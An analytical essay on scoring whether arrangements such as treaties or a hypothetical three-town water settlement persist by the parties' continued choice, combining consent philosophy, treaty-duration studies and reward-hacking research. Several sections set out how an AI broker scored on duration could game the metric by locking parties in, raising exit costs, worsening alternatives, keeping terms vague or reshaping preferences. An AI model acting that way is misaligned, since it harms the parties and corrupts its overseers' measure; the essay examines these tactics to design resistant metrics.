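# Measuring whether an arrangement lasts because its parties keep choosing it

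## Why duration alone does not show that an arrangement was chosen

People commonly judge treaties, constitutions, trade pacts and unwritten norms by how long they last. Each of these is an *arrangement*, meaning an agreement, institution or norm that binds several *parties* (persons, groups or states) over time. A *persistence metric* is a rule that turns an arrangement's history into a score for how well it lasted. The *scored agent* is whoever receives a reward that depends on the score, such as a mediator with a success bonus or an AI system whose developers use the score to train it.

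An arrangement can last because its parties keep choosing it or because they cannot get out. A metric that counted only the years of choice would have to measure *voluntary continuation*, which means, roughly, staying when one would still stay if leaving were feasible and a fair alternative were available. No established metric of this kind seems to exist. Economists, lawyers and political scientists have worked out many of the components it would need, and AI safety researchers have studied how agents exploit scores, but the improved scoring rules and the reservoir example that follow are invented for illustration.

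Duration is worth rewarding because much of an agreement's value lies in what people will build when they expect it to last. Three towns that share a reservoir, for example, will not lay new pipes if their water settlement may lapse next spring. Advanced AI raises the stakes. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) argues that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human, would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue a fixed set of values for millions of years or longer. The argument is about feasibility and gives little indication of how likely anyone is to try. According to Forethought, some kinds of stability may be crucial to the long-run survival of liberal democracy, but a stable institution with badly chosen and inflexible values could be an existential risk. Someone who rewards an AI for lasting results presumably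 hopes for the first kind of stability, but counting years alone rewards both equally.

That bare count is the simplest persistence metric. The *plain duration score* is one point for each year in which the arrangement is in force. Over a scoring period of $T$ years,

$$D = f_1 + f_2 + \dots + f_T,$$

where $f_t$ is 1 if the arrangement is in force in year $t$ and 0 if it is not. An outsider can compute $D$ from public records without asking anybody about motives, which is a real advantage.

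Suppose an AI system brokers water settlements, each among three towns that share a reservoir. A settlement sets how much water each town may draw and what each pays for upkeep, and it ends if any town leaves. The regional authority that hired the AI scores each settlement over ten years. Settlement A lets any town leave on one year's notice, and all three stay for the full ten years. Settlement B starts with the same rule, but at the start of year 4 the AI gets it changed so that a town can leave only if all three consent. B also lasts ten years. Settlement C has the same rules as A throughout, but one town gives the required notice and the settlement ends after year 5.

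A, B and C have plain duration scores of 10, 10 and 5. B ties with A, although for seven of B's ten years no town could leave by its own decision. C scores half as much, although nobody broke a promise and the towns may have wanted the arrangement for all five years.

### Six causes of survival

The regional authority hopes that continued choice explains why the settlement lasts, with each council periodically comparing it with the alternatives and deciding to stay. Poor alternatives can produce the same behavior. A town may stay because its only other water source is a well that is turning salty. Nobody is to blame for the well, and staying may still be sensible, but the ten points then reflect the state of the well as much as the quality of the settlement. The case looks worse if the AI itself removed an alternative by arranging for a neighboring district to stop selling water.

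Obstacles to leaving are easiest to see in consumer contracts. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, sued Amazon over its Prime subscription. The agency described a "four-page, six-click, fifteen-option cancellation process" (Fortune, 2025). Subscribers had to affirm on three pages that they wanted to cancel, according to the US broadcaster PBS. Amazon settled for $2.5 billion in September 2025. A customer who gave up on the third page would have gone on paying, and would look the same in a table of subscription lengths as a customer who loved the service.

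An arrangement can last through inattention even when nothing stops its parties from ending it. *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (Gray 2018) sorts international economic organizations since 1950 by what they do. It counts an organization as alive if it met at least once a year and made some progress toward its mandate. About 52 percent met this standard. Roughly 10 percent were essentially dead, and nearly 38 percent were what Gray calls zombies, which keep their offices open and hold meetings but get little done. The Arab Maghreb Union, founded in 1988, went dormant within four months, and in 2012 its members met in full for the first time in eighteen years. Yet one academic dataset that Gray examined codes the Union as "1" from its founding onward, just as a measure of duration alone would.

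In *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality*, a policy brief for the United Nations University, Gray (2026) proposes comparing an organization's meetings and activities with its own historical baseline. Gray warns that stagnation need not mean failure, because continued meetings can preserve legal authority and institutional memory until politics changes. Members might knowingly keep a quiet organization for that reason, or they might have forgotten about it, and activity data alone would not show which.

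An arrangement can also survive because someone has strengthened enforcement. Most agreements include some enforcement from the start, and parties often want it because each is more willing to commit if the others cannot cheat. Choice is in doubt when someone adds a monitor or an automatic fine later, and the towns keep complying because they fear a penalty they never agreed to. More strangely, an arrangement can survive because someone has changed what the parties want. Suppose the AI spends several years persuading residents that no responsible town would leave. Every council then votes sincerely to stay, the exit clause stays the same, and even an honest opinion poll shows support.

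### What survival showed about treaties

Legal scholars have used survival as a measure of quality. The United States can conclude an international agreement as a treaty, which needs two-thirds of the Senate, or as a congressional-executive agreement, which needs a simple majority in each house. The latter is politically easier to conclude and has most of the same legal effects, so some scholars doubted that the treaty was worth keeping. *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* (Nyarko, 2019) compared how long the two instruments last, using a statistical method from medicine that estimates how long patients live. According to Nyarko's short summary of the work, the study covered 7,966 agreements concluded between 1982 and 2012 and counted an agreement as ended when it dropped out of *Treaties in Force*, a list that the State Department publishes. Treaties lasted longer, even after Nyarko controlled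 for factors such as subject matter, partner country and president.

Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, objected that the comparison left out how long the parties had meant each agreement to last. Negotiators design most international agreements to be finite, judging by Koremenos's random sample of 234 from the United Nations Treaty Series. One example is the International Coffee Agreement of 1962, which set export quotas. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their dominance, while African producers with growing harvests wanted room to expand, and a limited term let both sides sign. The member states changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and over that time Brazil's share fell from 39.2 to 30.8 percent. Counting each document separately gives a string of short-lived agreements, even though the cooperation lasted about twenty-five years. It ended, on Koremenos's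 account, because the cartel had solved the problems it was for. Settlement C might be a similar case, but we can't tell from a score of 5 out of 10.

The legal scholar Swaine (2019) pointed out in *Samsons or Methuselahs?* that *Treaties in Force* does not record why an agreement leaves the list. The United States may have withdrawn, which bears on its reliability, but the other party may have withdrawn instead, or the two may have replaced the agreement with a newer one. Conversely, agreements that a party violates can stay on the list for decades, as can agreements that no longer matter to anybody, which Swaine calls "zombie pacts".

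These objections do not overturn the finding that treaties last longer, which may well be useful to a lawyer choosing between the two forms. They do weaken the inference from a longer life to a firmer commitment. They weaken even more any inference that the partners still want the agreement, which was not the question Nyarko set out to answer. Survival is some evidence that a party wants the agreement if it could lawfully have left, and many treaties allow withdrawal. A footnote in Nyarko cites earlier work by Koremenos in which 70 percent of a random sample of treaties had withdrawal provisions. The strength of this evidence depends on what the party would have lost by leaving and what alternatives it had, and neither appears in the list.

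### When someone is rewarded for the count

Nobody negotiated those 7,966 agreements to do well in Nyarko's analysis, but an agent that is being scored can act on whatever determines its score. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the general pattern as Goodhart's law: a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. Developers cannot reward an AI directly for the true objective, so they reward a proxy. Early in training, high proxy scores go along with real quality. Further optimization then shifts the system toward outputs that score well, even if their real quality has fallen.

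*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) derives part of this from a model of effort, adapting a 1991 result by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom. An agent divides a limited budget of effort among several dimensions of quality, and the evaluation covers only some of them. Let $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, be the degree to which the agent follows the evaluation rather than the aims of the person it works for. A dimension whose true importance is $w$ then has a weight of $(1-\lambda)w$ in the agent's decisions if the evaluation misses it, and $(1-\lambda)w + \lambda r$ if the evaluation covers it with a reward weight $r$. So the missed dimensions never get more effort than their importance warrants, and typically get less. In the reservoir case, the evaluation covers whether the settlement is in force but not whether each town would stay if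 it were free to leave.

The theorem predicts that an optimizer will neglect the towns' wishes. *Entrenchment*, which means making an arrangement harder to leave or change than its parties agreed to, goes beyond neglect. An optimizer has reason to work on whichever cause of survival adds another year with the least effort. Keeping three councils content takes new work every time rainfall or the population changes, while amending one clause takes a single negotiation and has an effect every year afterward.

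An example with invented numbers shows how large the temptation is. Suppose that in each year from year 4 on, each town has an independent 10 percent chance of wanting to leave, and that a departure ends the settlement at once, with no notice period. With open exit, the settlement survives a given year only if no town wants to leave, which has probability $0.9^3 = 0.729$. With unanimous consent, it survives unless all three want to leave in the same year, which has probability $1 - 0.1^3 = 0.999$. The AI could also act honestly and improve the terms until each town's chance of wanting to leave is only 5 percent.

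| What the AI does at the start of year 4 | Chance of lasting through year 10 | Expected points from years 4 to 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 11% | 2.4 |
| Halves each town's chance of wanting out | 34% | 4.0 |
| Gets the unanimous-consent rule | 99% | 7.0 |

The rule change raises $D$ by three points more than better terms do, but it leaves every town as likely to want to leave as before. An agent that maximizes $D$ has no reason to prefer better terms unless they are much easier to bring about.

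*Does the grand coalition form?* (Heitzig, 2026) models players who repeatedly sign and dissolve binding agreements, under a rule that either lets any member end an agreement alone or requires everyone's consent. If the players never err, they never dissolve an agreement that covers everyone, whichever rule applies. The rule matters when their choices include some random error. If everyone must consent, the chance that they dissolve an all-inclusive agreement shrinks exponentially as errors become rarer. That guarantee does not extend to the rule that lets one member end an agreement. In one four-player simulation, single players kept ending all-inclusive agreements, which were in force about 82 percent of the time.

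Towns might therefore reasonably choose unanimity at the outset to protect against one hasty vote. But payoffs in Heitzig's model never change, so it doesn't cover a town that signs gladly and regrets it after six dry years. The same rule keeps that town in an agreement it now wants to leave, and $D$ rises by the same amount whether the rule has stopped a mistaken departure or a well-founded one.

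Wang and Huang also conjecture, with only a partial formal analysis, that agents above some level of capability switch from gaming an evaluation to degrading it. Something similar happens on a small scale in Settlement B. While any town could leave on notice, each year of staying was some evidence of what the towns wanted. From year 4 on, a lone dissatisfied town would stay even if it wanted to leave, so the seven years that followed no longer provide that evidence.

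## What it means to continue voluntarily, and how to state it as a quantity

Philosophers debated whether staying shows consent long before anyone tried to measure it. John Locke argued in the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that only a person's own consent can put them under a government. Because hardly anyone had ever given such consent in words, he inferred it from conduct. Anyone who enjoys some part of a government's territory tacitly consents to obey its laws, whether they own land there, lodge for a week or merely travel on the highway. This consent lasts only as long as the enjoyment, so a landowner who sells their land is free to join another commonwealth. By contrast, a person who has expressly consented to membership remains a subject for good, unless the government dissolves or a public act releases them.

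Hume, in *Of the Original Contract* (1748), replied that staying implies consent only when a person thinks the matter depends on their choice. Most people, he observed, believe that they owe allegiance by birth. Even a person who sees staying as a choice may not be free to leave, like a poor peasant who knows no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages. Hume compared this peasant to a man who was carried onto a ship while he slept. The man does not freely accept the captain's authority by remaining aboard, because he would have to "leap into the ocean, and perish" to escape it. For Hume, the truest case of tacit consent is a foreigner who settles in a country after learning about its prince, government and laws.

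Hume also noticed that people can come to accept an arrangement because it has lasted. They obey a conqueror at first out of fear and necessity, then get used to the ruling family, and eventually consent willingly because it has ruled for so long. Their support is sincere by then, but it is poor evidence that they would have chosen the arrangement.

### Acceptable alternatives and realistic exits

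Robert Nozick, the libertarian philosopher, would use rights to decide whether the man on the ship stays by choice. On his account, a choice from a narrow set of options is still voluntary if nature narrowed them, or if other people did so while acting within their rights. Olsaretti (1998), in *Freedom, Force and Choice*, called this a moralised definition, because it makes whether a person chose voluntarily depend on whether somebody else behaved rightly.

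On Olsaretti's own account, a choice is non-voluntary if the person makes it because she believes she has no acceptable alternative. Acceptability is objective, so strongly disliking an alternative does not make it unacceptable, but having to go without food or shelter does. *The Concept of Voluntariness* makes voluntariness in this sense a necessary condition for holding people responsible for their choices. Econlib's *Trying the Free Market. Part II. Unacceptable*, a column critical of the account, quotes a comparison between a man who hands his money to a gunman because he would otherwise die and a worker who accepts any wage on offer because the alternative is severe hardship. On Olsaretti's account, neither chooses voluntarily, because neither has an acceptable alternative. The column objects that this counts the worker as forced even though nobody forced them.

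Whether someone continues voluntarily depends largely on why she stays. Bornschein (2022) explains in *Should Libertarians Reject the Free Market?* that someone whose only alternative to a job is starvation still works there voluntarily if she would have taken the job anyway. To apply the test, we have to imagine a better alternative and ask whether she would stay. We can't tell from her behavior, since she turns up for work in either case.

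Bornschein, who defends libertarians against Olsaretti, points out that if courts refused to enforce any agreement that a party entered because it had no acceptable alternative, they would have to refuse practically all contracts with extremely poor people. That would make it harder for those people to escape poverty. A scoring rule could do similar damage. If a water settlement earned nothing whenever a town had no decent alternative, an AI trying to earn points would avoid towns with failing wells, which most need a settlement.

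Political theorists have had a similar argument about religious and cultural groups. Chandran Kukathas holds that the right to leave is a member's only fundamental right against the group, and that it is enough to prevent oppression. Fagan replies in *Challenging the Right of Exit 'Remedy'* (2006) that some women have no effective option of leaving. The stronger demand, for "realistic rights of exit", takes its name from the subtitle of Susan Moller Okin's *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002). Okin holds that the individual's right to leave must override any right of the group.

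Ben-Porath (2010), in *Exit Rights and Entrance Paths*, describes what can happen when people have the right to leave but little else. Young men known as the "lost boys" left a polygamous Mormon sect in the United States, some by choice and others because its leader sent them away. Many of those who chose to go ended up unemployed or abusing drugs or alcohol, and their experience may have discouraged other boys from following. Ben-Porath proposes "entrance paths", meaning help with finding work and a place in civic life outside the group. These improve the alternative to staying without requiring the group to reduce what members lose by leaving, which might destroy the group. She cites the political theorist Jacob Levy for the view that a culture people could leave without losing anything would not be a culture.

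### The comparison in symbols

An outside observer can get from these arguments to a quantity by separating what a party would gain elsewhere from what it would lose by going. The formula below is an invented illustration, like the reservoir. For one party in one year, let $s$ be the value of staying. Let $o$ be the party's *outside option*, meaning what it would get if it left, and let $c$ be its *exit cost*, meaning what it loses by the act of leaving, for example through penalties, delay or retaliation. A party that makes the comparison stays when

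$$s \ge o - c.$$

A scored agent can make this true by lowering $o$ or raising $c$, so the test for voluntary staying replaces both terms with values that the agent has not touched:

$$s \ge o^* - c^*.$$

Here $o^*$ is the outside option the party would have had without the scored agent's interference. The *reference exit cost* $c^*$ is the exit cost the parties accepted at the start, and the scorer keeps it fixed.

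Suppose one of the three towns values its water settlement at $s = 50$ a year. It could instead buy water from a neighboring district, which it values at 60. The AI has not interfered with that option, so $o = o^* = 60$. The towns originally agreed on an exit cost of $c^* = 5$, but the AI has since had it raised to $c = 20$. Leaving would now give the town $60 - 20 = 40$, so it stays. At the original exit cost, leaving would have given it $60 - 5 = 55$, and it would have left. The plain duration score still goes up by a point for that year, even though the town did not stay voluntarily.

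The AI could get the same result by leaving the exit cost at 5 and persuading the district to raise its price, which would lower $o$ from 60 to 45. Leaving would again be worth only 40, while $o^* - c^*$ would still be 55. On Nozick's account the town would probably count as staying voluntarily, because the district has a right to set its own price and the AI has a right to make suggestions. A metric built on that account would let an AI ruin a town's alternatives by lawful means. The formula avoids this because it counts any interference by the AI, even if it violates no one's rights.

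In general, a party stays without staying voluntarily when

$$o - c \le s < o^* - c^*.$$

The width of this band is $(o^* - o) + (c - c^*)$, the amount the agent took away from the alternative plus the amount it added to the cost of leaving. In both versions of the example, the width is 15. If the agent has neither worsened the alternative nor raised the cost of leaving, the band is empty and every party that compares its options and stays does so voluntarily, so counting years would be an adequate measure.

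The target is the share of *party-years* in force that pass the voluntary test, where a party-year is one party bound for one year:

$$V = \frac{\text{party-years in force with } s \ge o^* - c^*}{\text{all party-years in force}}.$$

If the AI did not alter the outside options in any of the three settlements from the reservoir example, Settlement A, where exit was open throughout, scores 30 out of 30. Settlement C scores 14 out of 15, or 93 percent, although its plain duration score was half of A's. It loses one point because the town that gave notice spent year 5, the settlement's last, waiting to leave.

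Settlement B is harder to score because leaving required unanimous consent from year 4 on. The nine party-years before the change all count. In each of the seven later years, at least one town must have preferred to stay, because three towns that all wanted to leave would have agreed to do so. At least 16 of the 30 party-years therefore count, so $V$ could be anywhere from 53 to 100 percent, and the public record can't narrow that range.

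The difficulty is general, because nobody can look up $s$, which is a judgment the party makes, or $o^*$, which describes a world in which the agent behaved differently. Most proposals for telling free from forced continuation protect only one part of the comparison.

| Test | How it works | What it protects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exit conditions | Years count only while the parties can leave or amend at a cost close to the one they accepted | $c$ |
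| Renegotiation test | A check on whether the parties would make the same agreement again if they were free to bargain afresh | $o$ |
| Reaffirmation | At intervals, the parties say whether the arrangement should continue | Whether they make the comparison at all |
| Penalties | The agent loses points for changing an enforcer (such as a court or monitor) or a revision channel (a procedure for amending, suspending or ending the arrangement) | Control over who can alter $c$ and $o$ |
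| Limits on influence | The agent may not reshape what the parties want | $s$ |

The last row matters because the formula treats $s$ as given, however it was formed. An essay in Boston Review, drawing on Okin, similarly argues that in religious groups a right to leave is crucial but will not be sufficient for girls raised to accept subordination.

Both starred terms have weaknesses. The term $o^*$ removes only the agent's interference, so a town whose well has turned salty through nobody's fault can pass the test with a miserable settlement. Suppose $o = o^* = 20$, $s = 30$ and $c^* = 5$. By the formula, the town stays voluntarily, since $s = 30$ exceeds $o^* - c^* = 15$. Olsaretti would disagree if the salty well is an unacceptable alternative and the town is staying for that reason.

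Bornschein recounts an exchange between the philosopher Gordon Barnes and Olsaretti. Barnes imagined a traveler lost in the desert who meets someone willing to lead the way out. The traveler has no other option, but nothing unjust has happened. Olsaretti answered that the case changes if the guide will help only in return for ten years of work at subsistence wages. Bornschein doubts that even this guide contributes to the force on the traveler, since the guide didn't get the traveler lost. The formula doesn't distinguish the kind guide from the greedy one, because neither has changed $o$.

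One repair is to set a floor $a$, the value of a minimally acceptable alternative, and use the larger of $o^*$ and $a$. With $a = 45$, the town with the salty well fails the test, since 30 is less than 40. But the floor brings back the problem that Bornschein raised about the very poor, because the AI now does better by staying away from that town unless it can offer terms worth at least 40. The version without a floor seems better for rewarding the AI, since it counts only harm that the AI has done. A regional authority that wants to know how free its towns are could also calculate the version with the floor but keep it out of the reward.

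The trouble with $c^*$ is that the parties may have accepted a very high exit cost at the start. Locke's express consent is the extreme case, since a person who has given it can never leave by choice. If an AI writes an exit fee of 60 into the founding text, then $o^* - c^*$ is zero in the main example and the town passes every year, however little it gets from the settlement. Keeping $c^*$ fixed prevents the AI from raising the fee later, but gives it a reason to set the fee high before anyone signs. Somebody has to check separately whether the towns understood the original exit terms and had a real chance to refuse them.

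### Whose choice counts

The formula treats each town as a single chooser, a kind of shortcut Hume had a low opinion of. He wrote that in the English Revolution of 1688, which some of his contemporaries took as a model of government by consent, a majority of seven hundred people decided the matter for nearly ten million. He did not doubt that most of the ten million went along willingly, but nobody had given them a choice. He estimated that even in democratic Athens, counting women, slaves and foreigners, fewer than a tenth of those who had to obey the laws had ever voted for them.

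A town council is in a similar position. If 55 percent of residents in each of the three towns favor the settlement, $V$ is 100 percent when the scorer counts towns and about 55 percent when the scorer counts residents. A dissatisfied resident can move away, but someone with a mortgage and a local job may be about as free to do so as Hume's peasant.

Averaging can also hide a party that is stuck. Suppose that in Settlement B the same town wants to leave in each of the seven years after the rule change, while the other two are content. Then $V$ is still 23 out of 30, or 77 percent, even though the unhappy town's own figure is 3 out of 10. Publishing the lowest figure for any party next to the average would reveal this. The scorer should also fix the list of parties at the start. Otherwise the AI could promote a merger between the unhappy town and a larger, contented one, and the objectors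 would then be counted as a minority of residents instead of a separate party.

Locke and Hume differ on the problem of successors. Locke argued that a father cannot bind his children by any agreement, since a grown son is as free as his father was. But the father may attach conditions to his land, so a son who wants the estate has to join the commonwealth that protects it. Locke thought people fail to notice this consent because sons give it one at a time, as they come of age. Hume argued that newcomers must mostly conform to the government they find, for the sake of stability, because people are born and die every hour. If one human generation left all at once and the next arrived, as with silkworms or butterflies, the new generation could choose its government afresh.

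A scorer can estimate $s$ and $o^*$ for the people who live in the towns now, but $c^*$ comes from the founders. After thirty years, many residents will have inherited the exit cost along with their houses. Resetting $c^*$ periodically would respect Locke's point that parents cannot give away their children's freedom, but it would also weaken the assurance that made the towns willing to lay pipes. There may be no neutral interval for resetting it, so the least bad option is probably for the founders to choose one openly and write it into the settlement.

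$V$ does not count outsiders. A downstream village that loses its fishing because the three towns draw too much water contributes no party-years. The scorer could treat the village as a party, but would then need a rule for how much harm qualifies an outsider, and the formula does not include one.

### Free to leave, and still a poor result

Hume called the people's consent the best and most sacred foundation of government, but he thought it so rare that government needed other foundations too. An arrangement can be worth having even if its parties never chose it. Parties who are entirely free to leave can also end up with an agreement of the wrong length, which matters more to anyone who plans to reward $V$.

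*Dynamics of Risky Agreements* (Bowen, Lammert and Levkun, 2025) models an agreement that either of two sides may quit at any moment without penalty. The agreement favors one side, but neither knows which until they find out through disputes. Only the favored side ever wins a ruling, and it receives a payment when it does. Each side therefore stays only while it thinks it is likely enough to be the favored one.

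Suppose, using invented numbers, that each side would get 1 a year without the agreement. Under the agreement, rulings arrive once a year on average and the winner receives 3. A side that thinks it has an even chance of being favored expects 1.5 a year, so both join. After the first ruling, both know which side is favored. The loser now expects nothing from the agreement and leaves, after which each side gets 1. Their joint income falls from 3 a year to 2, although both chose freely throughout. If one side had instead begun with only a 20 percent chance of being favored, it would have expected 0.6 a year and never joined. The model has no side payments, which would have let the winner keep the other side in by handing over half its gains.

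Bowen and colleagues find that agreements like this end too early or never form. If rulings would come more often for one side than for the other, the absence of rulings is bad news for the first side, which may leave before it has lost a case. Their main real-world example is the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization, set up in 1995 to act as a final court for trade disputes. The United States came to expect rulings against its special protective tariffs, and in 2019 it disabled the body.

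The finding that such agreements end too early follows partly from the 2025 draft's assumptions that an agreement gives the two sides more in total than they would get apart and benefits outsiders for as long as it lasts. An earlier draft of *Dynamics of Risky Agreements* (Bowen, Lammert and Levkun, 2023) used a somewhat different model, in which one good result does not settle who is favored, and reported that agreements can last too long as well as end too early. Neither draft tests its model on data, so they show that free exit does not guarantee the right duration, but not how often real agreements end too early or last too long.

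In this model, the exit cost is zero and nobody has tampered with the outside options, so every party-year in force passes the test. $V$ is therefore 100 percent however long the agreement lasts.

The model also implies a way to game the score. In the 2023 version, vaguer agreements last longer because the parties learn more slowly who is losing, and clear precedents can end an agreement sooner. An AI that gets points for voluntary years could therefore leave the cost-sharing clause vague, or steer disputes into slow procedures, and each town would freely stay because it believed it might be the one that benefits. Slow rulings could even be good for outsiders. When Bowen and colleagues give outsiders enough weight in the 2025 version, the best rulings are as slow as they can be without putting the parties off joining. But the losing town would presumably want to know that it is losing, so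 the scorer would have to calculate $s$ from what an honest broker would have told the town rather than from what the town believes.

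## Giving credit only while exit and amendment are open

Of the quantities in the voluntary test, the exit cost $c$ is the easiest for an outsider to observe, because most agreements spell out their notice periods, fees and voting rules. A scorer can therefore improve on the plain duration score without asking anybody what they want. The scorer still counts years, but multiplies each one by an openness weight $w_t$ between 0 and 1, which reflects how free the parties were that year to leave or to amend the terms:

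$$E = w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2 + \dots + w_T f_T.$$

The crudest weight is a gate, which equals 1 in any year that meets a fixed condition and 0 in any other year. Suppose the condition is that each town can leave by its own decision within a year. Settlement A then scores 10 and Settlement C scores 5. Settlement B scores 3 instead of 10 because, from year 4 on, a town could leave only if all three towns consented.

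Gates are easy to explain and audit, but they award all of the credit or none of it. If the scorer accepts any notice period up to two years, an AI can lengthen a one-year period to 23 months without lowering its score. If people then dispute whether the period is 23 months or 25, a full point each year depends on the answer. An AI that has already lost the credit also gains nothing by easing exit unless it eases it enough to pass the gate.

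A graded weight avoids the abrupt cutoff. One simple choice is $w = \min(1, c^*/c)$, where $c^*$ is the agreed exit cost and $c$ is the current one. In the earlier example the AI raised the exit cost from 5 to 20, so each later year would earn a quarter of a point. The cap at 1 keeps the AI from earning extra credit by lowering the exit cost below what the towns agreed, which would undo the assurance they wanted.

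Even with partial credit, the AI may still score higher by locking the towns in. In the earlier calculation, it could expect 2.4 more years from year 4 on under open exit and 7.0 under unanimous consent. If years under unanimous consent earn half a point each, the rule change still brings 3.5 points against 2.4. The change stops raising the expected score only when the weight is below about 0.34. Over a fifty-year scoring period, the AI could expect only about 2.7 more years under open exit but about 46 under unanimous consent, so the weight would have to be below 0.06. A sensible scorer would probably reduce the weight gradually for small departures from the agreed terms, and set it to zero once a party has lost a right to leave that it had at the start.

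### What the scorer has to look at

A written right to leave is the first thing to check, but the text alone can mislead. Huikuri and Shim (2024), in *Never Let Me Go*, coded the exit clauses of 2,536 bilateral investment treaties, in which two states promise to protect each other's investors. Some of the treaties let a state leave at any time. Others bind it for an initial term of five years to several decades. The strictest allow exit only during a set window, and if a state misses the window, the treaty renews automatically. To compare these clauses, they calculated an "effective commitment period", the number of years a treaty would stay in force if one state moved to end it the day after ratification.

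Each year, a scorer could also ask when a town's last obligation would end if it gave notice that day. That date can be years away. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris climate agreement, which allowed no withdrawal in its first three years and then required a year's notice. The withdrawal took effect in November 2020, one day after a presidential election, and the country was out for only 107 days. A state that leaves the Energy Charter Treaty remains bound for another 20 years for existing investments. If an arrangement allows exit only during certain periods, the wait also depends on when a town decides to leave. For example, if a water settlement renews for ten years unless a town objects during one particular month, a town that changes its mind just after that month waits almost ten years.

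The next things to consider are penalties, including informal ones such as retaliation by the other towns, and whether a town that left would have a workable source of water. If the AI ruined that source, the deduction belongs under a separate correction for worsened outside options. If the source failed through nobody's fault, the AI's reward should stay the same, as already argued.

The weight should be the lowest of these inputs, because leaving takes several steps and a party blocked at any one of them can't leave. If the inputs were averaged, five perfect inputs and one zero would give 0.83, so an AI could shut the exit completely and keep most of its credit. The scorer should also work out the weight for each town separately and use the lowest of the three. Averaging across the towns would let the AI lock in the one town that wants to leave and lose only a third of a point.

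Past departures are better used to check the other inputs than as a multiplier in the score. Huikuri and Shim report that states unilaterally ended 176 investment treaties between 1995 and 2021, 75 of which were India's, and this is good evidence that exit was usable in practice. But a settlement that everyone likes will have no departures, so multiplying by the number of successful exits would penalize the AI for keeping its towns content.

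Amendment should count separately from exit, because a town that dislikes one clause may not want to leave. But the gap between the written rule and how people use it is harder to judge for amendment than for exit, and constitutional scholars have argued about it at length.

### Amendment rules and amendment habits

A constitution usually states how it can be amended, and historians know when it was, so the written rule is easy to compare with practice. In *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2014), Ginsburg and Melton concluded that the rule predicts change less well than "amendment culture", meaning shared attitudes toward amending in general, which they measured by how often a country had amended its previous constitution. Across 790 current and past constitutions, the features of the written rules never had a statistically significant effect on how often countries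 made amendments.

Tsebelis (2021), in *Constitutional Rigidity Matters*, disputes both the measure and the result. Tsebelis argues that if past amendment rates stand in for culture, the regression is largely predicting a variable from its own earlier value. This tends to inflate the apparent effect of culture and hide the effect of the rules. *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* points out that the measure also implies a fossilized culture in the United States, because Americans never amended the Articles of Confederation, their first constitution. The Articles were short-lived, so they seem a weak basis for judging two centuries of American attitudes.

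Tsebelis built an index of rigidity for 94 democracies by adding up the vote shares an amendment needs in each elected body that must approve it. A simple majority in parliament counts 0.5, and a referendum adds 0.5. Greece scores 1.10 because two successive parliaments must approve an amendment, one by three-fifths and the other by a simple majority. Smaller hurdles, such as a quorum or a delay between votes, add 0.01 each. Scores ran from 0.5 to 1.51. Countries with stricter rules amended less often, with a standardized coefficient of −0.335 ($p = 0.0003$). The index accounts for only about 11 percent of the variation in amendment rates, which is the square of that coefficient.

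The two findings conflict less than their titles suggest. Ginsburg and Melton included dictatorships, whose rulers may ignore the text, while Tsebelis counted only democratic years. Tsebelis also expects amendments to be rare under strict rules but to vary in frequency under lenient ones, where people may amend often or leave a text alone because it suits them. The data fit this pattern, and they fit better when Tsebelis counted only the minority of amendments that country experts had rated as significant.

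A constitution can be harder or easier to amend in practice than its text suggests. Contiades and Fotiadou, in *The Determinants of Constitutional Amendability* (2016), describe the United Kingdom, which has no entrenched amendment procedure but where politicians restrain themselves from changing the constitution. In Greece, the election between the two parliamentary votes on an amendment was meant to give the public a say, but Greeks normally vote on parties and candidates, so the election lengthens the process without testing opinion on the amendment. On this account, the main obstacle is distrust between the parties.

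A scorer who works from texts can assign a low weight when the rule is strict and people obey their rules, but a lenient rule alone does not justify a high weight. A low number of amendments proves little, since the parties may be content, so the outcome of serious proposals is more informative. The amendment channel is open if the least satisfied town has tried to change its water share and sometimes succeeded, but probably closed if the town's proposals never reach a vote, whatever the text allows.

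An index such as Tsebelis's would also need work before anyone attached a reward to it. It adds 0.01 for a delay between votes, apparently regardless of the delay's length. This simplification is harmless when the constitutions are already written, but an AI drafting a settlement to score well could insert a ten-year delay and have it scored the same as a ten-day one.

### Scoring what people are still able to do

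A scorer could count how many different outcomes a party can still bring about, instead of using a checklist. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) propose that AI systems should try to increase a general measure of this kind. The AI considers a wide range of possible goals and estimates how well a person could attain each one if she pursued it, without trying to guess what she wants.

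Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive a revised version largely from axioms. Let $C_g$ be the probability that a person would attain goal $g$, reduced by a discount factor for every step of delay. Her power, in bits, is

$$I = \log_2 \sum_g C_g^{\,\zeta}.$$

The exponent $\zeta$ is greater than 1, so reliable options count for more than uncertain ones. Heitzig and Potham regard 2 as the natural choice. With $\zeta = 2$, someone who can choose for certain between two outcomes has $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit. If they can only choose between two coin tosses, each with two different possible outcomes, they have $\log_2(4 \times \tfrac{1}{4}) = 0$ bits.

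The formula can easily serve as an openness weight, although Heitzig and Potham do not use it that way. If a town has two possible goals, being in the settlement and being out of it, the first counts 1 because the town is already in. If an attempt to leave succeeds with probability $p$ after $n$ years, and the discount factor is 0.9 a year, the town's power is $\log_2(1 + (0.9^n p)^2)$.

| Exit available to the town | Power in bits |
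| --- | --- |
| One year's notice, always honored | 0.86 |
| One year's notice, blocked half the time | 0.27 |
| Ten years' notice, always honored | 0.17 |
| Consent that the other towns never give | 0 |

Dividing each figure by the value under the original terms gives a weight between 0 and 1. If a settlement began with one year's notice and exit now takes ten years, its weight would be about 0.19. The same calculation reduces credit for both unreliable and slow exits.

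Heitzig and Potham then combine individuals in a way that protects those with least power:

$$P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}.$$

The larger $\xi$ is, the more the worst-off count. With $\xi = 2$ and three towns that each start with one bit, taking away one town's only choice lowers $P$ no matter how much freedom the other two gain, whereas an average over the towns could still rise.

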